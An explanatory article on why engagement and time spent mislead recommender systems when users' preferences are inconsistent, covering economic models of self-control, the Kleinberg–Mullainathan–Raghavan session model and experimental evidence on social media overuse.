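# Inconsistent user preferences in recommender systems: why time spent is a poor measure of what people want

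## Choosing to visit and failing to stop

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person. Recommender systems produce the feeds on X, TikTok and Facebook and the suggestions on YouTube and Netflix. Most of these systems learn from engagement, the recorded behaviour of users, which includes their clicks, their likes and above all the time they spend on the service or the number of items they get through.

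Engagement is a poor guide to what people want when their preferences are inconsistent, meaning that what they do in the moment differs from what they want on reflection. Someone chooses to open a video app for ten minutes of cookery and is still watching an hour later, without ever having decided to stay that long. The hour looks like a success in the service's records, and a system that learns from those records will recommend more of whatever produced it. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for about ten years, drawing on older economics research on self-control.

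### How an engagement ranking works

The people who run a service may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, or some civic good. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that these goals help little in choosing the next post for a user, because there is no good way to trace so small a choice to its long-term result. But the service can immediately measure whether and how the user reacts to each item in the feed. Almost every social media recommender therefore ranks items mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them.

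X, formerly Twitter, has published the most detail about the procedure. It released its engagement formula in 2023, and was the first major platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* In August 2026 X also published the code that ranks and filters its "For You" feed, along with the weights. It withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

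Antipov (2026) describes the ranking steps in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (a Russian-language report whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). The system gathers recent posts from accounts the viewer follows and searches for promising posts from everyone else. A model cuts millions of candidates down to a small selection. For each remaining post, it then estimates the probability that the viewer will like, reply to or repost it, copy its link, block its author, report it, or take one of many other actions. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total, then makes some adjustments for variety.

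A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.2% chance of copying the link and a 1 in 20,000 chance of reporting it. These contribute 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 and about −0.012, so the post scores about 0.128 before other actions are included and ranks above a post that scores 0.1. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

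Predicted viewing time is added to the same sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the weight of each predicted second at 0.004, though it is a weaker source because it is a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. At that weight, 125 seconds add as much as a like that is certain to happen. Each second adds the same amount whether the viewer was glad of it or regretted it.

Other services use different mixes of signals. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, and to give extra weight to videos that people watch to the end. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. It ranked by clicks until 2012, but switched because creators responded with sexualised and misleading thumbnails. The switch addressed videos that people opened and immediately abandoned, but not videos that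 they kept watching and later regretted, because watch time is misleading for those.

### Behaviour as evidence of what people want

These formulas rest on the revealed-preference assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, break this assumption into two premises. The first is that each user has a single utility function, which measures how much each option benefits that user. The second is that users pick the available option that benefits them most. If both premises hold, an engineer can infer benefits from users' choices without asking them.

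Early recommenders relied heavily on ratings, and in 2006 Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of how its customers would rate films on a scale of one to five. But behavioural data have a large practical advantage, because people produce them just by using the service, whereas they have to stop to rate something. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, grant that behavioural data are far more plentiful, that they predict future behaviour very well, and that in many applications they lead to recommendations that users respond to better. They cite Xavier Amatriain, who said, based on his experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that signals from behaviour beat explicit ratings "almost always".

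The assumption is convenient and often true. On a conference poster, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give the example of calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views may be the best. But clickbait also gets many views, and it is worth little to the people who click on it. There is little reason to expect these errors to cancel out over millions of users. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals over-represent fast emotional reactions, especially in high-volume settings, so a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would choose after thought. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but bring it no closer to what people would choose after thought.

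### The decision to come and the length of the stay

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example that most later work repeats. A guest at a party eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips before she realizes it. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that she enjoys chips and refills it. He may be right, but she may have been hoping he would move the bowl somewhere else, in which case refilling it makes her evening worse. If the bowl had held salad, she might have been pleased to see it refilled. The host cannot tell from how much she ate whether she wants more.

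A platform is in a harder position than the host. A restaurant knows the nutritional content of what it serves, while a platform has little or no data on what its users gain from a video. It also chooses from an immense and constantly growing stock, with fine control over what each person gets. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compare it to a host who can bioengineer chips to maximise how many the guest eats. They conclude that he should learn which foods cause trouble and give less weight to how much people eat when judging those foods, rather than ban chips. The foods that cause trouble also differ between guests, since some people cannot stop eating nuts and others have no difficulty with them.

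People usually decide whether to open a feed by weighing what they expect from the visit against what else they could do with the time. Once there, they often continue without deciding to, because the next item appears as soon as one ends and they follow its momentary pull. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by dividing the user into two parts. "System 2" looks ahead and decides whether to visit. "System 1" reacts to the item on the screen, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user moves to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 can end the visit only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The labels come from a well-known psychological theory, but the argument requires only that the two systems have these separate roles. Kleinberg and colleagues use this separation to show how a session can grow longer while its value to the user falls.

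Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, divides the user in the same way and adds that her intention can change from one session to the next. In one of his examples, a person opens a music service at work because she wants something calm in the background. If the service plays a singer she likes, whose songs are engaging and therefore distracting, she will listen for longer but her work will suffer. On an evening when she wants to relax, a long run of the same singer's songs may be what she came for. So whether a song is good for her depends on what she intends in that session. Shirali extends the point to a chatbot that charges by use, where a student may gain from a long conversation but an engineer with a quick question would prefer a short one.

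### Why a plan gives way

A person can want to stop and yet go on without being confused or changing her mind about what the options are worth, as a simple example shows. Suppose she values a future reward by dividing its worth by one plus the delay in hours. At bedtime she can either watch a clip worth 6 immediately or go to sleep and collect a benefit worth 10 an hour later.

| When she compares them | Clip | Sleep |
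|---|---|---|
| Two hours before bedtime | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |
| Half an hour before bedtime | 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 | 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4 |
| At bedtime | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |

She prefers sleep two hours before bedtime but switches to the clip half an hour before bedtime. The clip is still worth 6 and sleep is still worth 10; only the delay before each has changed. Impatience alone would not cause this reversal. If every hour of delay halved the worth of a reward, the clip would win by 6 to 5 at bedtime and by 1.5 to 1.25 two hours earlier, so she would never have planned to sleep. Her preference reverses because she discounts steeply over the next hour and less steeply over later ones. A recommender records the clip as her choice because it observes her at bedtime, when the app is open.

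Anwar and colleagues sort the economic explanations of such behaviour into three families. The bedtime example fits time-inconsistent preferences, a family they trace through Strotz, Akerlof, Laibson, and O'Donoghue and Rabin. In this account, a single person ranks the options differently at different times because she gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. If this account is right, a designer can learn something by asking people what they want before the temptation arrives.

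Thaler and Shefrin instead described a person as two selves, one forward-looking and one short-sighted, in which the short-sighted self has more influence over what the person does. Fudenberg and Levine later developed a similar model, and the division into system 1 and system 2 takes the same approach. The two selves can conflict at a single moment, and the designer has to work out which one controlled a given action.

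Gul and Pesendorfer modeled temptation without a second self, treating it as a property of the options alongside their intrinsic value. They studied how it affects both choice and commitment. A person may prefer an evening when the clip is unavailable to one when it is available. A designer who takes this view has to estimate both how much each item is worth to the user and how tempting it is. Anwar and colleagues build on this idea because it lets them predict which items people will pick without claiming anything about how their minds work. In all three accounts, choosing an item does not mean benefiting from it, and records of clicks and minutes are unlikely to settle which account is true.

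People also differ in how well they know their own weakness. Economists call an agent naive if she expects to follow her current plan and sophisticated if she foresees that she won't. Two hours before bedtime, both want to go to sleep on time. The naive agent takes her phone to bed, sure that she will leave it alone, and then watches the clip. The sophisticated agent leaves her phone in the kitchen and sleeps, but she also gives up any harmless use of it.

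Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 is sophisticated, meaning that when it decides whether to open an app, it accounts for the time that impulse will take afterwards. This explains why a person may avoid a service yet spend hours on it when she does visit, or why a very heavy user may announce that she is deleting her account. Treating a visit as evidence of considered preference also depends heavily on this assumption. If users are naive, they misjudge how long impulse will keep them on the app, and even their decision to visit will overstate what the service is worth to them.

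### A wrong model of the user and a wrong incentive

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want. Recommenders are a simple example of this problem. Engineers cannot write "what this user wants" into the code, so they infer an objective from behaviour and have the system maximise it. When the inference is wrong, better optimisation makes matters worse, because the system gets better at finding items that people cannot put down. Shirali notes that language model developers often make the same assumption of consistent preferences when they train models to win human approval.

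In a model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, a platform that aims only at its users' welfare still goes wrong, because it can observe only their engagement. The more familiar explanation for social media's problems is money. Companies tune their feeds for session length and return visits because they can sell the attention, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute concludes that the feeds serve advertisers first and users second. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary of the model, calls this kind of explanation natural but argues that the trouble lies deeper than the profit motive. Someone who wrote a free browser plugin to re-rank a feed for a user's benefit, with only that user's activity to go on, would also end up putting the most engaging items first.

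Netflix is a useful case because it relied on subscriptions rather than advertising for most of its history. Ekstrand and Willemsen report that Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out at a 2014 recommender conference that the company could not use its key measure, people watching films, to distinguish customers who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it. The case suggests that removing advertisements would not fix the modelling error, though it does not completely isolate that error, because a subscription business has its own reasons to encourage long hours of viewing.

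A theoretical model cannot show how much of the harm on real services comes from each source. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for them, a result that fits either explanation. The two can also compound each other, since a company that earns more from longer sessions has little reason to find out whether its users regret them. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that profit may be a large part of the problem, but they reply that even then a regulator would need a sound model of users to decide which practices to restrict.

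Ekstrand and Willemsen were early critics, within recommender research, of what they called behaviourism, which is building and judging recommenders by what users do and ignoring what users say whenever the two disagree. They allowed that behaviour is sometimes the better guide, because a person who says one thing and does another may not understand her own desires. But she may also be dissatisfied with her behaviour and want to change it, and then every recommendation based on her past actions reinforces what she is trying to stop. They proposed asking her, since her recorded behaviour can be the same in both cases.

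## How a session can grow longer and worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues base their argument on a small mathematical model of one visit to a feed. They circulated it in February 2022, and *Management Science* published it online in November 2023 and in print in September 2024. In the model, the value of the user's time and three properties of the content determine how long she stays and how much she gains, but the platform can observe only how long she stays.

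### Two phases of a visit

The user consumes items one after another. While her interest lasts, each item brings her an average benefit v, judged by her considered preference. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else, her outside option, which would have brought her W, so her average net gain is v − W per item.

After each item, there is a probability q, called the span, that the user still gets value from continuing. With probability 1 − q, she gets no value from anything else she watches during the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the same equations describe a user who arrives with a capacity she cannot observe and fills part of it with each item, if that capacity follows an exponential distribution.

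The user may stay on the app after she is done, because system 2 can end the visit only after an item that fails to appeal to system 1. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, called its moreishness. The visit therefore has a valued phase, which lasts until she is done, and an impulsive phase, which lasts from then until system 2 can end the visit.

The valued phase always contains one item. It contains a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so its expected length is 1 + q + q² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − q). The impulsive phase can be empty, because the last item she wanted may not appeal to system 1. It contains at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Together these give the length of the visit:

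expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She gains v − W on average from each item in the valued phase. In the impulsive phase she gains nothing from the item and still gives up her outside option, so she loses W each time:

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 estimates this net utility before the user opens the app. If it is negative, she stays away and the length of her visit is zero. The formulas hold even if the items that appeal to system 1 also tend to be the valuable ones. Because the chance of being done is the same after every item, a visit worth starting is worth continuing for as long as her interest lasts, so system 2 never has a reason to leave early.

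### Equal lengths, unequal worth

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The valued phase then lasts two items on average, and each gives a net gain of 2. The table shows how the visit changes as the content becomes more moreish but is otherwise unchanged.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she values | Items taken on impulse | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
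| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

All the additional items fall in the impulsive phase, so each reduces the visit's value to her by exactly 1. At a moreishness of 0.8, the visit is worth no more to her than staying away. Above 0.8 she stops visiting, and her session length drops from six items to none.

With no impulse and content that stays interesting for longer (p at 0 and q at 2/3), the average session is again three items long, but its net utility is 6, twice what she got from a session of the same length at a moreishness of 0.5. A feed with p at 2/3 and q at 0 also averages three items per session, but she wants only one, takes two more on impulse and ends up with a net utility of 0.

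Collecting more data on session lengths would not help the platform distinguish the feed worth 6 from the feed worth 0. The two probabilities affect session length in the same way, so swapping them leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. Both feeds produce the same share of one-item sessions, the same share of two-item sessions, and so on.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) used phone and smartwatch data to examine which social media sessions people regretted, and its findings fit this division of the session. The gap between intended and actual duration explained regret about twice as strongly as duration did. Participants also described knowing that they were overrunning and carrying on anyway, much as system 2 does in the impulsive phase. They regretted a session more when it displaced something they valued, such as sleep or work, as one would expect if each unwanted item lowers net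 utility by W. However, people report regret afterwards, and it need not correspond closely to the net utility in the equations.

### Three ways for engagement to rise

A platform's operator cannot set p, q and v directly. It can change observable features of the content, such as topic or format, but it does not know what combination of moreishness, span and value each choice of features will produce. The content manifold is the set of all the combinations it can reach. Operators often explore this set with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of the service to different users and compare the results. Kleinberg and colleagues use three simple manifolds to show what happens when a well-meaning operator judges these tests by session length.

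Suppose first that every available change improves quality, so moreishness stays at zero while span and value rise together. Moving from a span of 0.5 and a value of 3 to a span of 0.6 and a value of 3.1 lengthens the session from 2 items to 2.5 and raises net utility from 4 to 5.25. With a span of 0.75 and a value of 3.25, the session lasts 4 items and net utility is 9. An operator that always keeps the version with longer sessions therefore also keeps the one with higher net utility.

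If the available changes affect only moreishness, the results are those in the table above. The first few tests look just as encouraging, because sessions get longer, but each change leaves the user worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on this manifold the content with the longest sessions always gives the user a net utility of zero. Session length rises with moreishness for as long as she keeps visiting, so an operator that maximises session length will keep increasing moreishness until she is about to stop visiting.

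If the operator goes slightly further, she quits. The operator sees engagement climb steadily until the user goes "cold turkey", which it can't explain if it believes that longer sessions mean happier users. Across a population the change would be less abrupt, because people's alternatives differ. With the same content, a user whose outside option is 1.5 quits once moreishness passes 0.67, while one whose outside option is 0.5 stays until about 0.91. The operator would see visitors gradually leave while the remaining ones stayed longer, and it can test for this pattern.

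The third manifold is probably closer to ordinary experience, because things that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable. In it, value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, while q stays at 0.5 and W at 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Value (v) | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.29 | 3.29 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 3.85 | 7.7 | 0 |

A little moreishness helps her here. When p is near zero, each small increase adds about twice as much value to the two items she wants as it takes away through unwanted ones. But the impulsive phase grows faster and faster as p rises. Her utility peaks near p = 0.29 and is back to its p = 0 level by p = 0.5, where a further increase takes away twice as much as it adds. Engagement keeps rising until about p = 0.85, where a visit of nearly eight items is worth nothing to her on balance.

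The early benefit depends on how much enjoyment comes with the moreishness. If v rises by α for each unit of p, the user benefits at first only if α is greater than W(1 − q), which is 0.5 in this example. If α is lower, she is best off with no moreishness. The published proposition omits this case, since the best level of moreishness in it is always above zero, but the formula in its proof covers it.

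So neither "more engagement is better" nor "less moreishness is better" is always true. On the third manifold, an operator that had made only small changes could find that longer sessions went with happier users, but it would be wrong to assume that this would continue. The manifolds are illustrations, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave it to empirical work to find out what content on real platforms looks like.

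### Feeds that mix several sources

Most feeds combine different kinds of content, such as sports highlights and science videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform draws each item at random from several sources, the user behaves as if there were a single source whose moreishness, span and value are weighted averages of those of the individual sources. The user decides whether to continue before she sees the next item, so only its expected properties affect her decision. A platform with a few sources can therefore produce any weighted average of their parameters by changing how often it draws from each. A reminder to take a break can be treated as one more source, with low moreishness and low value.

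Mixing two sources averages their parameters, but not their session lengths or utilities. Suppose two sources both have a value of 3 and a span of 0.5, with W again at 1, but one has no moreishness and the other has a moreishness of 0.9. A feed of only the moreish source would have a net utility of −5, so the user would never open it. An equal mixture has a moreishness of 0.45, and a visit lasts about 2.8 items and has a net utility of about 3.2. Sessions are longest when the average moreishness is 0.8, with eight items in nine coming from the moreish source. An operator maximising engagement would therefore fill most of the feed with material that the user would refuse to visit on its own, and include just enough of the other source to keep her coming back.

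### Where engagement misleads and where it is safe

Kleinberg and colleagues then ask what can go wrong on any manifold, whatever its shape. Their Theorem 4.1 compares the content that maximises engagement with the content that maximises the user's utility. If each is strictly better than the other by its own measure, at least one of two things must be true:

- The engagement-maximising content has higher moreishness.
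- The engagement-maximising content has a longer span but a lower value per item.

To prove this, suppose the engagement-maximising content is no more moreish than the content that is best for the user. Its impulsive phase then lasts no longer, so its sessions can be longer only if its valued phase is longer, which requires a greater span. If its value per item were also at least as high, the user would get at least as much from each of a larger number of items and lose no more to impulse. It would then be at least as good for her as the other content, which contradicts the assumption that the other content is best. Its value per item must therefore be lower.

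A needlessly long tutorial can have a longer span but a lower value than a short one. Suppose a short set of instructions has a value of 6 per item and a span of 0.5, while a drawn-out series has a value of 2.5 and a span of 0.8. Neither is moreish. The short set takes two items and is worth 10 to a user, while the series takes five and is worth 7.5. She willingly watches the whole series because she still needs the information, and a platform that ranks by engagement will show it to her. Tools that help people control their impulses would not prevent this loss.

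*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also finds that users can lose utility without impulsive choices, though for a different reason. In its model, users repeatedly choose between the best item on offer and an outside option. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the system starts without information about which users are which. Optimising for engagement can then greatly reduce users' utility. A policy that begins with a mixture of popular and niche items, and learns from what people choose, comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and utility if the platform is patient enough. This works because users' choices in the model are informative about their tastes, so it would help less against moreishness, where the choices are misleading.

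Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless. No content may be very moreish, and all content must have roughly the same value per item. More exactly, suppose that moreishness never exceeds α and that every value lies within β of some common figure v₀. By choosing the most engaging content instead of the best content, the platform then costs the user at most

2β × (length of the best session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

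Suppose the common value is 3 and the best session has two items and is worth about 4 to the user. If moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and values vary by no more than 0.1 either way, she loses at most about 0.56. If moreishness can reach 0.5, the limit rises to 3.5, which is most of the session's value, so the guarantee is very weak. Differences in value add more to the limit in longer sessions, because she can lose a little on every item.

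These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Engagement was a perfect guide on the quality manifold even though value varied there, because value and span rose together. The conditions concern moreishness and value, which the operator cannot observe, so it needs another source of information, such as a survey, before it can rely on the theorem.

### If enjoyment fades gradually

In the basic model, the user's interest is all or nothing, and it is no more likely to end after the fortieth video than after the first. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which enjoyment fades steadily, so that the average values of successive items are v, γv, γ²v and so on, where γ is a fixed fraction. System 2 now has a reason to leave before all the enjoyment is gone. It continues as long as the items it expects to consume before its next chance to leave are worth at least the time they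 will take, and after that it leaves at the first opportunity.

The table shows what happens if v is 3, W is 1 and each item is worth 80% of the previous one.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.7 |

Utility still falls as moreishness rises, and the user still quits entirely when utility reaches zero, at a moreishness of about 0.91. But engagement now drops by one item each time the risk of getting stuck leads system 2 to plan an earlier exit, and then starts to rise again. This is why sessions are shorter at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.5. Utility doesn't jump at these points, because the user is almost indifferent between leaving and staying for one more item when she changes her plan.

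Fading enjoyment makes session length somewhat harder for the operator to interpret. In the basic model, shorter sessions among people who still visit are a sign that moreishness, span or both have fallen. When enjoyment fades, shorter sessions can also mean that a careful user has become more wary of the feed.

### Habits and changing feeds

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the items in a session are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. They argue that a session is usually short compared with the stock of suitable content, so the items at the end should resemble those at the beginning. This assumption is reasonable for a feed that stays the same throughout the visit, but less so for one that adjusts to each response. They acknowledge that their model leaves out dynamic updating.

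The model also assumes that the user does not change over time. Its concept of moreishness, the pull of the next item, is narrower than addiction. Models of addictive goods also describe how past consumption changes what a person later gains from consuming or abstaining. There is evidence that such habits matter. The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme, describes a study in which researchers combined the results of an experiment on social media use with an economic model. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit formation, accounted for 31% of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure combines the effects of self-control and habit, so it does not isolate the impulsive phase.

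Habits could change the conclusions. If heavy use today makes a person more impulsive tomorrow, a two-week A/B test will miss part of the harm. Heavy use could also make her other activities less rewarding. In the earlier example, if the user's outside option falls from 1 to 0.5, she will tolerate a moreishness of 0.91 before she quits, instead of 0.8. Her worse alternatives would keep her visiting and make her net utility from each visit look higher.

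Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for such effects in two short-video datasets, one with about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers and the other with records of 1,411 users of the Chinese service Kuaishou. They estimated how a user's preference for the current video depends on how long she watches it and how much she has already watched in the session. Earlier watching had a positive effect in both datasets. They report that the pull of the videos first strengthens and then weakens, with an average "addiction duration" of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other. If the pull does change this way, p is not constant during a session.

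The evidence for that is weak, however. Xu and colleagues measure preference by adding the predicted chance of a click to the proportion of the video that the user watched, so they infer the user's utility from the behaviour whose meaning is in doubt. A user who enjoys the videos more and more would produce the same result as one who is hooked. Their formula for past watching also gives each video only a tenth of the weight of the one before it, so one or two videos make up nearly all of the total. And they treat any gap of more than an hour as the start of a new session, so their analysis provides little evidence about habits that form over weeks.

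*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) simulates a user whose choices combine habit with deliberation and depend on her history. The recommender's influence on her also changes over time. Such a simulation can help compare policies, but its results depend on the habits its designers put into it.

### Users who steer the feed

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user can visit or stay away, and can leave when system 2 is able to act, but nothing she does affects what the platform shows her next. Shirali also lets her refuse particular items so that the algorithm learns what she wants. System 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 determines how long the engagement lasts. The two models are closely related. Shirali treats everything that system 1 consumes after a single decision by system 2 as one item, and the session lengths then match those of the earlier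 model if they follow the same kind of distribution.

The main case has two kinds of item. Tempting items keep everyone engaged for longer, but some users benefit more from the other kind. After each response, the algorithm updates its estimate of the user's type and recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement. Suppose tempting items keep a user engaged twice as long as the ones she would rather have. She then has to accept tempting items less than half the time for the algorithm to favor the others. Each time she refuses one, she loses the smaller benefit it would have given her.

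This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. If users like her are too rare to affect what the algorithm shows by default, she must plan over more than R/(R − r) interactions, where R is her benefit from the items she prefers and r is her benefit from the tempting ones. Shirali calls this threshold the burden of alignment. It is 5 interactions if the benefits are 10 and 8, and 10 if they are 10 and 9. A less patient user accepts everything, and the algorithm keeps serving her tempting items.

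The required horizon is shorter if she can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as pressing an extra button to show that she is not interested. With benefits of 10 and 8, tempting items that hold her twice as long, and a button press that reduces her benefit by 1, the horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because she no longer has to refuse so much content to make her preference known. These results assume that she knows what each kind of item is worth to her and that the algorithm is given its users' strategies, so people on a real service may find it harder to steer the algorithm.

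### Users who do not foresee the cost

The most important assumption is probably that system 2 correctly estimates what a visit will be worth. Sudden quitting depends on it, and so does the result that the most engaging content leaves the user with a net utility of zero rather than less. To make this estimate, she only needs an accurate idea of how her visits tend to turn out, which she might get from experience without knowing p, q or v.

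A naive user in the first example expects to stop as soon as she is done. She ignores the impulsive phase, so she predicts a net utility of 4 at every level of moreishness. At a moreishness of 0.9, she stays for 11 items and her net utility is −5. At 0.95, she stays for 21 items and her net utility is −15. She keeps coming back, so the operator never gets the warning that her leaving would have given, and engagement can grow without limit as moreishness approaches 1. Experience might correct her forecast, but it doesn't always. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sagioglou and Greitemeyer, who found that people expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse.

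Banchio and colleagues model a market with both kinds of user. Unlike the well-meaning operator in the earlier model, the platforms in this market seek profit. They choose how much harmful content to show, defined as content that lowers a user's well-being but makes her stay longer. Rational users consider the harm when they decide which platform to join, while naive users do not. Once they have joined, both kinds spend the same amount of time there, so they differ only in how they decide to join.

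On a single platform, harmful content increases the time users spend but may drive rational users away. The platform therefore shows little harmful content if many of its users are rational and a lot if few are. The caution of rational users thus also protects naive ones, but only when there are enough rational users to be worth keeping.

Competition does not reliably solve the problem. Banchio and colleagues add a rival that is at least slightly weaker than the dominant platform. If few users are rational, the dominant platform shows as much harmful content as it can and keeps the naive users. The rational users go to the rival, which can take all the benefit of the visit from them because they have no good alternative. Strengthening the rival then helps no users. If an intermediate share of users are rational and the dominant platform's advantage is large enough, users are worse off than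 under a monopoly. A monopolist would limit harmful content to keep the rational users, but a dominant platform with a rival would have to limit it further to keep them, and it makes more profit by letting most of them leave.

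## Evidence that people consume what they do not endorse

Mathematical models can show what would happen if people kept using a platform after they had stopped benefiting, but not how often people do so. Researchers have looked for two kinds of inconsistency in real behaviour. In the first, people stay too long, even if they have no complaint about the individual items. In the second, they spend their time on items they would have left out if they had chosen the contents of the feed themselves.

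Whether people watch more than they want to and whether they watch things they would rather not see need different measurements. A woman who enjoys each of forty videos may still wish she had stopped after ten, and a survey about each video would miss this. A man may spend exactly the half hour he planned, but on political quarrels he would rather not see, and measuring his screen time would not reveal the problem.

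### Separating habit from self-control problems

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) provides the most careful estimate of how much time people spend on social media beyond what they want, which is 31% of their use, or 48 minutes a day. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who completed the study and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which initially averaged 153 minutes a day.

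Economists use "addiction" to mean habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, combined with self-control problems like the one in the bedtime example. Habit formation alone is not necessarily harmful, since people also form habits around things they are learning or investing in. Habit formation and self-control problems both increase screen time, so an analyst who sees only the total cannot tell them apart. Allcott and colleagues therefore ran two randomised treatments, one for each.

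To detect habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which suggests that they valued much of that time at less than $2.50 an hour. After the payments stopped, their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, because the money alone would have reduced use only while the payments lasted.

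To detect self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. Limits were optional, and there was no reward for setting them. Someone who always sticks to her plans has no use for a limit, because it can only stop her from doing what she wants at the time. Yet 89% of the group set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had them in the last three weeks of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

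The payments also help to measure the strength of temptation, because they show how much people respond to a known incentive. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, while the limits reduced it by about 24 minutes a day in their first six weeks. If the change in use is proportional to the incentive, the temptation to use these apps is about as strong as a payment of $1.07 an hour (2.50 × 24 ÷ 56).

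Habit then enlarges the effect. By Allcott and colleagues' estimates, if a person cuts her use by one minute a day and keeps it up, her weaker habit eventually cuts it by about another half minute. That half minute leads to a further quarter of a minute, and so on, for a total of about two minutes. The 24 minutes therefore grow to about 48. Roughly half of the 31% is a change the researchers observed directly, and the rest depends on a model of how habits would develop after the experiment.

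### How far to trust the 31%

Some of the researchers' choices probably make the estimate too low. They assumed that the limits removed all temptation, although most participants could postpone a limit, and many did. If participants had kept strictly to the limits they set, their use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day from its initial level. The sample was also younger, more educated and more female than the American population, and the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to match national demographics.

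Other features of the experiment point the other way. Participants with limits spent about 12 more minutes a day on other apps, which offset roughly half of the time they saved. The surveys also guided them to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the limits without this guidance would have had less effect.

People may also set limits because they think researchers want them to. That would explain a burst of interest at the start, but it is a weaker explanation for why participants kept their limits for six weeks after the final survey. Those who set tighter limits also tended to report more symptoms of addiction and to put a higher price on keeping the limits. When participants chose between the payment for cutting their use and a fixed sum, 24% said they valued the payment more highly because they wanted an incentive to use their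 phones less.

The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. But they gave similar answers about their ideal use for 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic may have increased their screen time without making their self-control much worse. The age of the data is a more serious problem. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that short-form video has grown dramatically since then and may have changed the nature and amount of overuse. They also caution that the participants were all adults, although much of the policy debate is about children.

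Participants differed widely from the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. When asked directly, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. An operator that assumed everyone overstayed by 48 minutes a day would be badly wrong about many users.

The experiment also measured how well people predict their own use. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. On average, they were closer to the sophisticated user in the session model than to the naive one, though this doesn't rule out a naive minority.

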